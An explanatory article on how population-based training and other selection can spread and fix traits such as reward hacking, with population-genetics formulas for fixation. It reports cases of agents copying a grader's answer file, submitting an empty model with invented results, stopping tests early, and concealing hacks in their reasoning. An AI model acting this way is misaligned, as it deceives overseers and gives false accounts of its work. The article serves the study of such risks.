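# How Selection in Population-Based Training Shapes Which Model Traits Become Fixed

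## Background: populations of models, selection and fixation

In population-based training, developers train several machine-learning models side by side, score them at intervals, and replace the weakest with copies of the strongest, which then continue training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method at DeepMind and tested it on game-playing agents, machine translation and image generation. As in animal breeding, selection can also spread traits that nobody scored, because a copy inherits everything about the original. If one model has found a way to cheat on its test, a few rounds of copying may leave a group in which every model cheats. Whether that happens depends on how much the cheating raises the model's score, and on a good deal of luck.

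### Training a model and selecting among models

A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn inputs into outputs. A training run sets the weights by giving the model data or tasks, measuring how well it did, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. That direction is the gradient. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose outside this process, such as how large each shift should be. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run, from which training can resume.

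Gradient training changes a model's weights, while selection decides which models continue, and in how many copies, without changing the weights. Population-based training alternates the two. In the game-playing experiments of Jaderberg and colleagues, each agent trained for between one and ten million steps before being compared with others again. Selection needs only a numerical score, not the differentiable objective that gradient training requires. The same researchers could therefore select translation models directly on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that gradient methods usually cannot optimise. Selection could equally use the pass rate on a safety test.

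*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses a numerical example to compare selecting models with a test and training them against it. Suppose that nine in ten training recipes produce a misaligned model, meaning one that does not pursue what its developers intended, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of a hundred models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones will pass, so developers who discard every failure and keep the first model that passes will get an aligned model half the time. Now suppose they penalise failure during training instead, and that a tiny change to the weights can turn a fail into a pass. Training will then probably find that change, and the chance of alignment will stay near 10%. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, objects that signals cannot be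 neatly divided into those for training and those for checking, since an ordinary training objective already contains many rough proxies for alignment.

Population-based training falls between these cases. Each round selects only from existing models, but the selected models then train further and are scored again on the same metric. Over enough rounds, this process can optimize for a high score much as gradient descent does.

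### Ten models and three rounds of copying

In a simple example, ten models are learning to write code, and an automatic grader runs tests on their programs. One model has found a trick where its programs stop the tests early and report success. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this trick and two others in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. The ten models are the population, the pass rate is the score, and the trick is a trait, a property that a model either has or lacks. After each round, the developers delete the two lowest scorers and make one copy each of two top scorers. This rule, in which copies of the top fraction replace the bottom fraction, is called truncation selection.

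Suppose the trick always beats honest work. In round one, the exploiter and the best ordinary model are each copied once. From round two on, exploiters fill both top places.

| Round | Exploiters | Ordinary models | Successors per exploiter | Successors per ordinary model | Selection coefficient *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | 9 → 8 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 → 4 | 8 → 6 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
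| 3 | 4 → 6 | 6 → 4 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 1.25 |

A model that stays in place counts as its own successor. Biologists call the expected number of successors fitness. A trait's selection coefficient, *s*, is the proportional advantage in fitness that the trait gives. In round two an exploiter left 2.67 times as many successors as an ordinary model, so *s* is 1.67. Selection intensity describes the whole round instead of one trait. It is the number of standard deviations by which selection raises the mean score, before any losses in inheritance.

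After two more rounds, all ten models have the trick. The trick has then reached fixation, and the chance that a trait starting in one model does so is its fixation probability. A lineage, meaning a model and everything copied or derived from it, can also reach fixation. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the family trees of two of their experiments and found that, in each, every final agent descended from a single initial agent, although other branches had survived for a long time.

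The example leaves out the noise in real scores. The exploiter might have a bad round and be eliminated before another model copies it. The trick could also spread by chance. Even if it had no effect on the score, the model carrying it would have the same one-in-ten chance as any other of becoming the ancestor of the whole population. This kind of random change is called drift. Drift is stronger when the effective population size is smaller, where effective size means the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift.

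Suppose the exploiter also happens to flatter its users, which the grader doesn't measure. Every copy of the exploiter will flatter users too. The flattery is hitchhiking, which means it spreads because it is in the same model as a trait that raises the score.

Copies do not stay identical, however. Each goes on training, often with altered hyperparameters, and any resulting difference between parent and copy counts as a mutation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out the standard bookkeeping for both forces, the Price equation. Write *z* = 1 for a model with the trait and *z* = 0 for one without it, so that the mean of *z* is the trait's share of the population. Let *f* be a model's fitness, *f̄* the mean fitness, and *z′* the expected value of *z* in its copies. Then, from one round to the next,

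change in share = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + mean of (*f*/*f̄*)(*z′* − *z*).

The covariance is the change due to selection, and the remaining term is the change due to mutation. In round two of the example, the covariance is 0.2 and the mutation term is zero, so the share rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

What counts as an individual is partly a choice. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) counts each fixed amount of computing power as one individual, so a model running on more hardware makes a larger population. For questions about training, the natural individual is the model or checkpoint that receives a score.

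### Why a score comes apart from true value

The exploiter in the example was reward hacking, which Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, defines as getting high reward through weaknesses in the evaluation instead of by doing the intended task. In one of Thaman's cases, an agent had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte service log, which should have taken about eight steps. It found a file of the grader's answers in a nearby folder and copied them in two steps. Another agent had to build and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the submission checker, saw that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

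This can happen because developers can seldom measure what they want. For example, they want a repaired program but measure whether it passes tests. As Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?*, passing tests only approximates a correct fix, and training reinforces cheats that pass as readily as real repairs. Population-based training has two such gaps. The first is between the objective that the gradient follows and the metric used for selection, which Jaderberg and colleagues describe as what they actually care about. The second is between that metric and what developers want. In translation, they may select for a high BLEU score, but they want a translation that a reader can rely on, and selection can act on that reliability only through the score.

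Deception is harder to define. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, define it by its function, without requiring intent. A system's signal is deceptive if it leads a receiver to a belief that conflicts with the system's own, the receiver then acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. This definition excludes hallucination, in which a model produces false or unfounded content and gains nothing from the receiver's response. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a stricter notion, strategic deception, which requires a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, uses a weaker definition, which labels a model's belief deceptive if it looks good on an alignment test but has negative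 true value, whether or not the model misleads anyone.

The functional definition suits questions about selection best because a score depends only on how a behaviour affects the evaluator. A misleading behaviour can therefore spread whether or not the model intends to mislead.

Reward hacking and deception are separate traits, though they often occur together. Hu and colleagues trained four open models on programming problems with an exploitable grader, then read the reasoning that accompanied confirmed hacks. Two of the models hid the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of this reasoning. The other two did so in close to 100% of it, although no part of the reward was for concealment.

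*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, another Alignment Forum post, stresses that identical behaviour in training can come from different motivations and lead to very different conduct after release. Two models that cheat equally well for different reasons get equal scores, so selection on those scores favours neither, and drift and hitchhiking determine which motive becomes universal.

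### Four structures of selection

Population-based training in the strict sense repeatedly copies the winning models, as in the ten-model example. A trait spreads because each round makes more copies of the models that carry it.

Far more often, developers select only once. They train a few models, or save many checkpoints of one, and release whichever does best on their tests. A trait can go from rare to universal in one step, since every copy in use comes from the chosen checkpoint. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the post that the clarification above follows up, treats this testing as a separate selection pressure that often works against the training reward. The tests should weed out models with unintended motives, but they may also favour a model that behaves well in order to be released.

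A third structure, known as evolution strategies, updates a single model instead of copying successful ones. It makes many slightly altered versions of the model, scores them all, and moves the original's weights towards an average of the alterations in which higher scorers count for more. A trait spreads only if the alterations that produce it tend to raise the score across many versions, so one unusually successful variant has little effect.

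Models may also write their own successors. Harris represents this as a branching tree of programs, in which each program proposes descendants and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. A trait spreads if the programs that carry it design descendants that keep the trait and continue to get computing power, so the whole lineage's success matters more than one program's immediate score.

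Real projects mix these. Population-based training itself ends with a single choice, when the developers keep the best member of the final population.

### How a trait arises, spreads and disappears

Selection explains only whether a trait spreads, not where it comes from or whether it can later disappear. The first exploiter among the ten models had to come from something else, usually gradient training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish training without certain hacks that the reward would have favoured, because they never tried them.

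Some evidence suggests that models learn to exploit tasks during training. Thaman compared two models built on the same base, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning (training by reward for results), exploited the tasks 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. However, all of the later training differed between the two models, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also warns that such rates are specific to the tasks and set-up used. Gui gave coding models 20 hard problems in a sealed environment from which the answers could not leak, and nearly all the models searched for the answers anyway. Gui's explanation is that they had learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. That seems likely, but the experiment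 tested finished models and did not observe the learning itself.

Spread does not even require anyone to copy weights. Hu and colleagues showed clean models some programs by a reward-hacking model, all of which had passed the exploitable grader, and then set them new problems. With ten such programs to look at, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. Passing programs can in turn become examples for the next model, and the researchers derive a condition for the hack to grow along such a chain. While hacks are still rare, each step multiplies their share by

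*R* = *kθ*₁/*u*₀,

where *k* is the number of examples, *θ*₁ the chance that a model adopts the hack when exactly one example contains it, and *u*₀ the model's rate of passing when none does. With five examples, a 10% chance of adoption and a 40% pass rate, *R* is 1.25 and the hack spreads. Raise the pass rate to 80% and *R* falls to about 0.63, because programs without the hack now crowd it out.

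A rare trait can disappear through competition or chance, but neither can remove it after fixation. When every model has the trait, *z* no longer varies, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and selection cannot make the trait less common, even if a new score heavily penalizes it. The population can then lose the trait only through mutation, most obviously further training that removes it from at least one model, or through developers bringing in a model from outside.

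## How population-based training copies its best models

How a trait spreads in population-based training depends on how often one model overwrites another, which model supplies the weights, and how much the copy changes afterwards.

### The training loop

Jaderberg and colleagues built the algorithm from five functions. Each model has its own worker, a process that trains it and stores its weights, hyperparameters and latest score. The worker repeats this loop:

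1. *Step* makes one update of gradient training with the current hyperparameters.
2. *Eval* measures the score. For game-playing agents, this was the mean reward over the last ten episodes, where an episode is one play-through.
3. *Ready* checks whether the model has trained for long enough since its hyperparameters last changed. Translation models became ready every 2,000 steps and image generators every 5,000, which gave each up to 200 chances to copy in a full run.
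4. *Exploit* compares the model with others in the population. If the model does badly enough, the worker discards its weights and hyperparameters and loads those of a better model.
5. *Explore* changes the copied hyperparameters. It either multiplies each one by 0.8 or 1.2, or draws a new value from the original range.

Workers coordinate through shared storage, without a central program. Each posts its scores and checkpoints there and reads the others' when its own model is ready. At any moment, some models have just been overwritten while others are halfway through training, so the neat rounds of the ten-model example are a simplification.

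The exploit step copies all the weights. The algorithm cannot identify which part of a network produced the high score, so it cannot copy only that part. The explore step doesn't change the weights, so a new copy computes exactly what the original computes, including on inputs that nobody has tested. In the Price equation, the mutation term is therefore zero at the moment of copying, and only further training can make it nonzero.

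### Three rules for copying

Jaderberg and colleagues tried three versions of the exploit step. In one, truncation selection, they had each model in the bottom 20% of the population copy a model drawn at random from the top 20%. In a population of 40, the eight weakest models each copy one of the eight strongest, so one strong model may be copied three times and another not at all.

Under the t-test rule, a worker compares its model with another chosen at random. It applies Welch's t-test to the last ten episode rewards of each, which estimates whether the two averages differ by more than noise would explain. The worker copies the other model only if that model has the higher average and the difference passes the test. The binary tournament also picks a random opponent, but any higher score is enough, so a lucky score leads to a copy more easily.

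*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, a mathematical treatment from 2026, uses a smoother rule. Each network occasionally picks a network to copy with probability proportional to exp(*F*), where *F* is the score. A network that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. As in the original algorithm, copying leaves the weights unchanged and adds random noise only to the hyperparameters.

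### Training on one measure and selecting on another

Jaderberg and colleagues use a toy problem to show how copying can optimise a metric that differs from the training objective. The problem has two weights, *θ*₀ and *θ*₁. The aim is to maximise

*Q* = 1.2 − (*θ*₀² + *θ*₁²),

which is highest when both weights are zero. Gradient training cannot see *Q*, however, and follows a substitute:

*Q̂* = 1.2 − (*h*₀*θ*₀² + *h*₁*θ*₁²).

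Two workers have hyperparameters *h* = (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each starts with both weights at 0.9. If they train separately, each reduces one weight to zero and never changes the other, so both finish with *Q* = 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker worker instead copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly alters its hyperparameters, the pair reaches the true maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement comes from the copying, because it selects for higher *Q*, which neither worker's gradient follows.

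Copying the best models is useful when the selection metric is close to what developers want. But if the metric has a flaw, copying will favour models that exploit it, so removing a flaw from the training objective is not enough.

In the translation experiment, models improved more on the data used to select them than on separate test data. The researchers selected models by their BLEU score on one set of sentences, where population-based training raised the score from 23.71 to 24.23. On a separate test set, the score rose from 22.30 to 22.65, a gain about one-third smaller. Differences this small could be noise, but a smaller gain on the test set is expected when models are selected on other data. *Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training* (Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists overfitting to the validation data among the problems that its variant of the method has to correct.

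When Jaderberg and colleagues trained image generators, they selected models with one score and reported results with another, so that the population could not overfit to the reported score. The models were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Both scores were versions of the Inception score, a common measure that is high when an image classifier assigns each generated image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. Selection used a small, faster classifier trained on CIFAR, a collection of small pictures, while the reported results used the standard classifier, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection.

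The gain in the CIFAR score, from 6.38 to 6.80, carried over to the ImageNet score, which rose from 6.45 to 6.89. But populations that used truncation and the binary tournament had nearly the same CIFAR score, at 6.80 and 6.77, while their ImageNet scores were further apart, at 6.89 and 6.74. A second score of this kind can reveal that a generator exploits a quirk of one classifier. It is less likely to reveal a weakness that both classifiers share, because both scores apply the same calculation to a classifier's output.

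### The results of 2017

In the game experiments, the researchers compared population-based training with random search, in which the same number of agents trained separately with randomly chosen hyperparameters. For translation and images, they compared it with a baseline they had tuned heavily.

| Task | Models | Measure | Baseline | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels in 3D | 40 | % of human performance | 93 | 106 |
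| Atari, 4 games | 80 | % of human performance | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, 6 small games | 30 | % of human performance | 36 | 39 |
| English to German | 32 | BLEU on test set | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | ImageNet Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

These networks are now of historical interest. Even in 2017, the translation model was a small version that the researchers did not present as state of the art. The results still showed that copying during training could beat separate runs on quite different tasks.

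Jaderberg and colleagues tested which part of the copying mattered by training populations of 20 on four DeepMind Lab levels. In one version, workers copied and altered hyperparameters but kept their own weights. In another, workers copied weights but did not change their hyperparameters.

| Level | No copying | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
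| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe colour | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

The full method performed best on three of the four levels. The researchers also conclude that copying weights alone brings some improvement, but the evidence for that is weaker, since copying alone helped on two levels and hurt on the other two.

If workers copy only hyperparameters, an unwanted trait stored in one model's weights, such as a cheating trick, stays in that model. At most, copying can spread a training setting that makes other models more likely to learn the trick themselves.

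### Family trees

The family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew, one for image generation and one for Atari, each led back to a single initial model. They attribute this partly to the copying rule. Label every initial model as a founder, and let each copy take the label of the model it came from. When a worker copies, it replaces one label with another that is already in the population. If *L*ₜ is the set of founders with living descendants after *t* copies, then

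*L*ₜ₊₁ ⊆ *L*ₜ.

The number of founders can therefore fall but never rise. It falls whenever a worker overwrites the last descendant of a founder. If scores are noisy enough for this to happen to any founder's line, a long enough run will end with one founder, even if all the initial models were equally good.

The winning founder's traits did not necessarily take over the population, because its descendants kept training and could gain or lose traits at any time. Suppose there are four models with founders A to D, and an asterisk marks a model that has learned to cheat.

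| Event | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D |
| Model 4 copies model 1 | A | B | C | A |
| Model 1 learns to cheat | A* | B | C | A |
| Model 2 copies model 4 | A* | A | C | A |
| Model 3 copies model 4 | A* | A | A | A |

Founder A has reached fixation, but only one model in four cheats. If model 1 is overwritten next, the cheating will disappear even though every model will still descend from A.

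The last common ancestor, the latest checkpoint from which the whole population descends, is more informative about inherited traits. In the table, this is model 1 when model 4 copied it. All four final models inherited whatever was in its weights then, except what later training changed. A trait that arose afterwards is universal only if several branches learned it separately. As copying continues, the last common ancestor moves forward in time, so a trait learned halfway through a run can still become universal.

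The trees also show how much models change after being copied. In the image experiment, almost every model improved on its parent's score, but in the Atari experiment, some models scored far below their parents even late in training.

### How luck spreads

Reinforcement learning depends partly on chance, because an agent can learn only from rewards it happens to find. Jaderberg and colleagues remark that population-based training quickly copies agents that explore luckily to more workers, so the whole population benefits from one agent's discovery. They present this as an advantage, and it is one when the discovery is the goal in a maze. The same process would also spread an agent that stumbles on a flaw in the scoring.

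In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of copying. They trained 32 agents to control simulated robots, all with the same fixed hyperparameters, and had the bottom quarter copy the weights of the top quarter. Any advantage over 32 separate runs had to come from spreading the weights of agents that happened to train well. Copying beat separate training on two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but did worse on others. The researchers attribute the worse results to a loss of diversity as the population fills with copies of the same few agents.

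In full population-based training, which also changes hyperparameters, copying the best models can hurt performance over a long run. On Walker2D, population-based training scored 3,822 points after 50 million training steps, compared with 3,309 for random search. After a billion steps, it had reached only 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. The models that looked best early on had taken over the population, but they were not the ones with the most room to improve.

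### Use in 2025 and 2026

Population-based training is still used mainly for reinforcement learning in games and simulated robotics. Doulazmi and colleagues describe it as popular among reinforcement learning practitioners. Its best-known successes include agents that reached human level in Quake III's Capture the Flag and grandmaster level in StarCraft II.

Population-based training was applied to language models later. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues wrote in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (November 2026) that the method had "seen little use" in post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. Their system, one of the first systematic attempts, trains eight copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5, on puzzles, mathematics, programming and personal-assistant tasks. In most of these tasks, a program checks each answer and supplies the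 reward.

Their copying rule is stricter than the 2017 versions because scores on small validation sets are noisy. It overwrites a model only if the model is in the bottom quarter and trails the best model by more than a threshold. The threshold is either the standard deviation of the population's scores or 5% of the best score, whichever is larger. If the best model scores 80% and the standard deviation is two points, the threshold is four points. A bottom-quarter model at 75% would be overwritten, while one at 77% would keep its weights and have only its hyperparameters changed. Even so, the eight-model puzzle run made 82 replacements, about ten per model.

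Xu and colleagues also tested copying without changing the hyperparameters. The table shows puzzle accuracy near the end of training, with the best and worst models identified by validation score.

| Starting settings | Models | Separate training | Copying only | Copying and altered settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | Average | 75.4% | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| Well tuned | Best | 78.0% | 77.8% | 78.1% |
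| Well tuned | Worst | 73.0% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| Poor | Average | 40.9% | 70.1% | 76.4% |

With well-tuned settings, copying hardly changed the best model's score but raised the worst by more than four points, shrinking the gap between them from five points to 0.2. Closely related models would show this pattern, although similar scores do not prove that the models behave alike in other ways. With poor settings, copying rescued models whose training was collapsing, and altering the hyperparameters added another six points.

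Two features of this system change the earlier argument about founders. All eight models start from the same pretrained network, so they all share its traits from the beginning. Training changes only a small set of added weights called an adapter, and only traits that appear during post-training can start out rare. The system also keeps every evaluated checkpoint. A model that needs replacing can copy an old checkpoint whose score matches or beats the current best, so a lineage that has vanished from the population can return.

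*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway et al., 2026) applied a related method to a seven-billion-parameter coding model. Its population has four teachers, which write programming problems, and four students, which solve them. Every ten training updates, offspring of the higher-ranked teachers and students replace the weakest teacher and the weakest student. Some offspring have random noise added to part of their weights, and others combine the weights of two parents, so a trait could be weakened or lost when an offspring is created. Skills survived well, however, and the offspring recovered their parents' level of reward within about 20 updates.

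The population averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 17.3% for a single model that wrote and solved its own problems. Copying explains at most part of this gain, because one teacher paired with one student already beat the single model on most benchmarks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues consider separating the two roles the main cause.

### Counting unwanted traits

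No published study seems to have tracked how common an unwanted trait was in such a population from one round of copying to the next, though some describe bad habits. Doulazmi and colleagues mention simulated humanoids that settle into running on one leg, which is hard to escape because almost any departure from it lowers the reward at first. They add that *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022) had already noted that this simulated robot is difficult to train.

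The closest measurements come from a setting where no weights are copied. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) placed AI agents in teams of 4 and 16 and gave them 17 problems over three rounds. After each round, the agents received a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record from zero to three. This design can measure how cheating spreads by example, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, but not how it spreads by inheritance.

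Xu and colleagues nearly had the right conditions. Before their main experiments, they found that the checker for two arithmetic puzzles accepted forbidden operations, so models could hack the reward. In another puzzle, about half the boards were unsolvable by mistake, so a model could earn about half the marks by always answering "no solution". They sensibly corrected these faults, but did not report how many models had exploited them.

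Leaving such a fault in place would make a useful experiment, but it would need careful design. The sliding puzzle was one of 36 puzzle types, so if all types counted equally, the "no solution" trick could add at most about 1.4 points to a model's overall score, well below the four-point gap in the example above. The trick would therefore rarely cause a replacement by itself. All eight models could still end up with it, either because they were copied from a model that had the trick but won for other reasons, or because each learned it separately from the same faulty checker. To tell which had happened, researchers would have to test the saved checkpoints for the trick and compare the results with the family tree.

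## The probability that a rare trait takes over a population

Until someone measures how unwanted traits spread in population-based training, we have to use theory to estimate how often one would take over. Biologists worked out most of that theory for genes. In *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, Kimura (1962) credits Ronald Fisher with the first quantitative treatment, in 1922. The results apply to any population in which some members leave more copies than others, as long as the copying resembles one of a few simple schemes.

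### Two schemes of random copying

The standard models are Wright–Fisher and Moran. In both, the population stays at *N* members, each member either carries the trait or does not, and every copy is perfect.

The Wright–Fisher model replaces the whole population at once. For each of the *N* places in the next generation, it draws a parent at random from the present one, and the same parent may come up several times. Suppose there are *j* carriers, and each has 1 + *s* times a non-carrier's chance of becoming the parent. Each place then goes to a carrier with probability

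*j*(1 + *s*) / [*j*(1 + *s*) + *N* − *j*].

The draws are independent, so the number of carriers in the next generation follows a binomial distribution. For a trait with current share *p* and no effect on fitness, *Diffusion Processes in Population Genetics* (Taylor, 2009) shows that the expected share stays at *p* and the variance of the change in one generation is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Random fluctuations are therefore smaller in larger populations.

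Chance can eliminate a rare trait immediately. If one model in ten carries the trait and has no advantage, each draw misses that model with probability 0.9, so all ten draws miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A 10% advantage lowers this only to 32%.

Moran (1958), in *Random processes in genetics*, modified the scheme so that births and deaths happen one at a time. Each step copies one member, picked with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces a member picked at random. A carrier has fitness *r* and a non-carrier has fitness 1, so *r* = 1 + *s*. Since every member is equally likely to be deleted, a carrier leaves about *r* times as many copies as a non-carrier before it is deleted. A generation is *N* steps, enough to replace each member once on average.

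Population-based training looks more like Moran's scheme, because workers copy at different times and the rest of the population stays in place.

### The chance for a single carrier

The fixation probability in the Moran model has an exact formula, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive in a few steps. With *j* carriers, the number of carriers rises by one if the step copies a carrier and deletes a non-carrier. It falls by one if the reverse happens. The two probabilities are

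up = [*jr* / (*jr* + *N* − *j*)] × [(*N* − *j*)/*N*],

down = [(*N* − *j*) / (*jr* + *N* − *j*)] × [*j*/*N*].

Dividing the probability of a loss by the probability of a gain leaves 1/*r*, however many carriers there are.

Now let *φ*(*j*) be the chance of eventual fixation from *j* carriers, so that *φ*(0) = 0 and *φ*(*N*) = 1. The chance now must equal the average of the chances after the next step, which means that

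up × [*φ*(*j* + 1) − *φ*(*j*)] = down × [*φ*(*j*) − *φ*(*j* − 1)].

Each additional carrier therefore adds 1/*r* times as much to the chance of fixation as the carrier before it. The first adds *φ*(1), the second *φ*(1)/*r*, the third *φ*(1)/*r*², and so on. All *N* increments together must come to 1:

*φ*(1) × (1 + 1/*r* + 1/*r*² + … + 1/*r*ᴺ⁻¹) = 1.

Summing the geometric series gives

*φ*(1) = (1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − *r*⁻ᴺ).

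If *r* = 1, all *N* terms of the series equal 1, so the chance is 1/*N*. For a trait that starts with *j* carriers, the same reasoning gives a chance of (1 − *r*⁻ʲ)/(1 − *r*⁻ᴺ), or *j*/*N* when *r* = 1.

| Relative fitness *r* | *N* = 10 | *N* = 40 | *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.1 | 0.148 | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| 1.01 | 0.105 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
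| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.020 | 0.0000004 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.0017 | practically 0 |

In a population of ten, a trait that cuts fitness by 10% takes over about 6% of the time, more than a third as often as a trait that raises fitness by 10%. In a population of forty, the harmful trait takes over 56 times less often than the helpful one. A score that mildly penalises an unwanted trait will therefore not reliably keep it out of a small population.

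A new trait with a 10% advantage also usually fails to take over, with a failure rate of 85% in a population of ten and 91% in a population of forty. Enlarging the population further hardly changes this. Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo (2015), in *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes*, note that a favoured trait's chance of taking over never falls below 1 − 1/*r* and settles at that value in large populations. A single carrier needs to be copied twice as often as its rivals to have at least an even chance in a population of any size.

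Most favoured traits that fail to take over are lost early. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* describes how a favoured mutation must first escape random loss while it is rare, after which its rise is nearly deterministic once it is common enough. In a population of forty with *r* = 1.1, the chance of fixation is 9% when one member carries the trait, 39% when five do, 63% when ten do and 87% when twenty do.

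### Kimura's formula

Exact formulas like Moran's are uncommon. Kimura found an approximation that covers many more cases by treating the trait's share as a quantity that changes continuously. This approach, called the diffusion approximation, needs only the mean *M*(*x*) and variance *V*(*x*) of the change in one generation when the share is *x*. From a starting share *p*, the fixation probability is

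*u*(*p*) = ∫₀ᵖ *G*(*x*) d*x* / ∫₀¹ *G*(*x*) d*x*, where *G*(*x*) = exp(−∫ 2*M*(*x*)/*V*(*x*) d*x*).

In the Wright–Fisher model with a constant advantage, *M* is *sx*(1 − *x*) and *V* is *x*(1 − *x*)/*N*. The ratio 2*M*/*V* is then just 2*Ns*, and for a single carrier the formula reduces to

*u* = (1 − e⁻²ˢ) / (1 − e⁻²ᴺˢ).

Kimura's version has 4*Ns* in the exponent because his formula describes organisms with two copies of each gene. A model has one set of weights, so the single-copy version applies here.

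The derivation assumes that the population is large, that the trait's share changes little in any one generation, that the next change depends only on the present share, and that the rules stay the same over time. Kimura's formula reproduces an earlier approximation by Fisher. Moran (1960), in *The survival of a mutant gene under selection. II*, gives a more specific condition for this approximation, which holds when both *s* and *s*²*N* are small.

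The diffusion formula's errors are modest even outside that range. For a thousand members and *s* = 0.1, *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* reports a fixation probability of 0.1813 from the formula and 0.1761 from an exact calculation.

Kimura's formula and Moran's give different takeover probabilities because they describe different copying schemes. In a population of ten, Kimura's gives 0.21 for a trait with a 10% advantage and 0.035 for one with a 10% disadvantage, compared with 0.148 and 0.059 under Moran's. Selection is about twice as effective in the Wright–Fisher scheme, which Kimura's formula describes, because drift is weaker there. Drift is stronger in Moran's scheme because some members are replaced almost immediately while others last a long time and leave many copies, regardless of whether they carry the trait.

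According to a rule of thumb named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, a slightly favoured new trait in a large population fixes with a probability of about 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring (*Haldane's formula in Cannings models*). In the example with a thousand members, multiplying that variance by five lowers the fixation probability from 0.18 to 0.04, and halving it raises the probability to 0.33. Two training systems could therefore give a trait the same average advantage but differ eightfold in how often it takes over.

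### When drift decides and when selection does

In both formulas, what matters most is the product *N*|*s*|, the population size times the size of the advantage or disadvantage.

When *N*|*s*| is well below 1, drift dominates. For small *s*, Moran's formula gives a fixation probability of approximately 1/*N* + *s*/2, close to the neutral value of 1/*N*. With ten members and *s* = ±0.01, *N*|*s*| is 0.1, and the table gives a probability of 0.105 for the beneficial trait and 0.096 for the harmful one, compared with 0.100 for a neutral trait. An observer would need thousands of runs to tell which of the two traits helped.

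When *N*|*s*| is well above 1, selection dominates. A favoured trait's probability of fixing no longer depends on *N*, while a harmful trait's probability falls exponentially as *N* grows. With a thousand members and the same 1% effect, *N*|*s*| is 10, and the helpful trait is more than 20,000 times as likely to fix as the harmful one.

Kimura describes the boundary in another way, drawing on work by the animal breeder Alan Robertson. When selection is weak, the total expected rise in a trait's share before it fixes or disappears is about *N* times the expected rise in the first generation. In a population of ten, selection therefore raises the expected share by only about ten times the first generation's rise before drift settles the outcome.

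Selection in a population of ten therefore distinguishes poorly between traits that change the copying rate by much less than 10%. With forty members, the figure is 2.5%. The score difference needed to produce a given change in copying rate depends on the copying rule.

### Traits that keep coming back

A trait that fails once may get another chance. Let *μ* be the probability, per member and per generation, that a non-carrier acquires the trait. New carriers then appear at a rate of *Nμ* per generation. If each either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, then

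fixations per generation = *Nμ* × *φ*(1).

For a neutral trait, *φ*(1) is 1/*N*, so the population size cancels and the rate is *μ*. A larger population produces more carriers, but the trait has a proportionally smaller chance of spreading from each one to the whole population.

| Relative fitness *r* | Appearances for an even chance, *N* = 10 | Appearances for an even chance, *N* = 40 | Rate of fixation, *N* = 10 | Rate of fixation, *N* = 40 |
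|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 | 8 | 1.5*μ* | 3.7*μ* |
| 1 | 7 | 28 | *μ* | *μ* |
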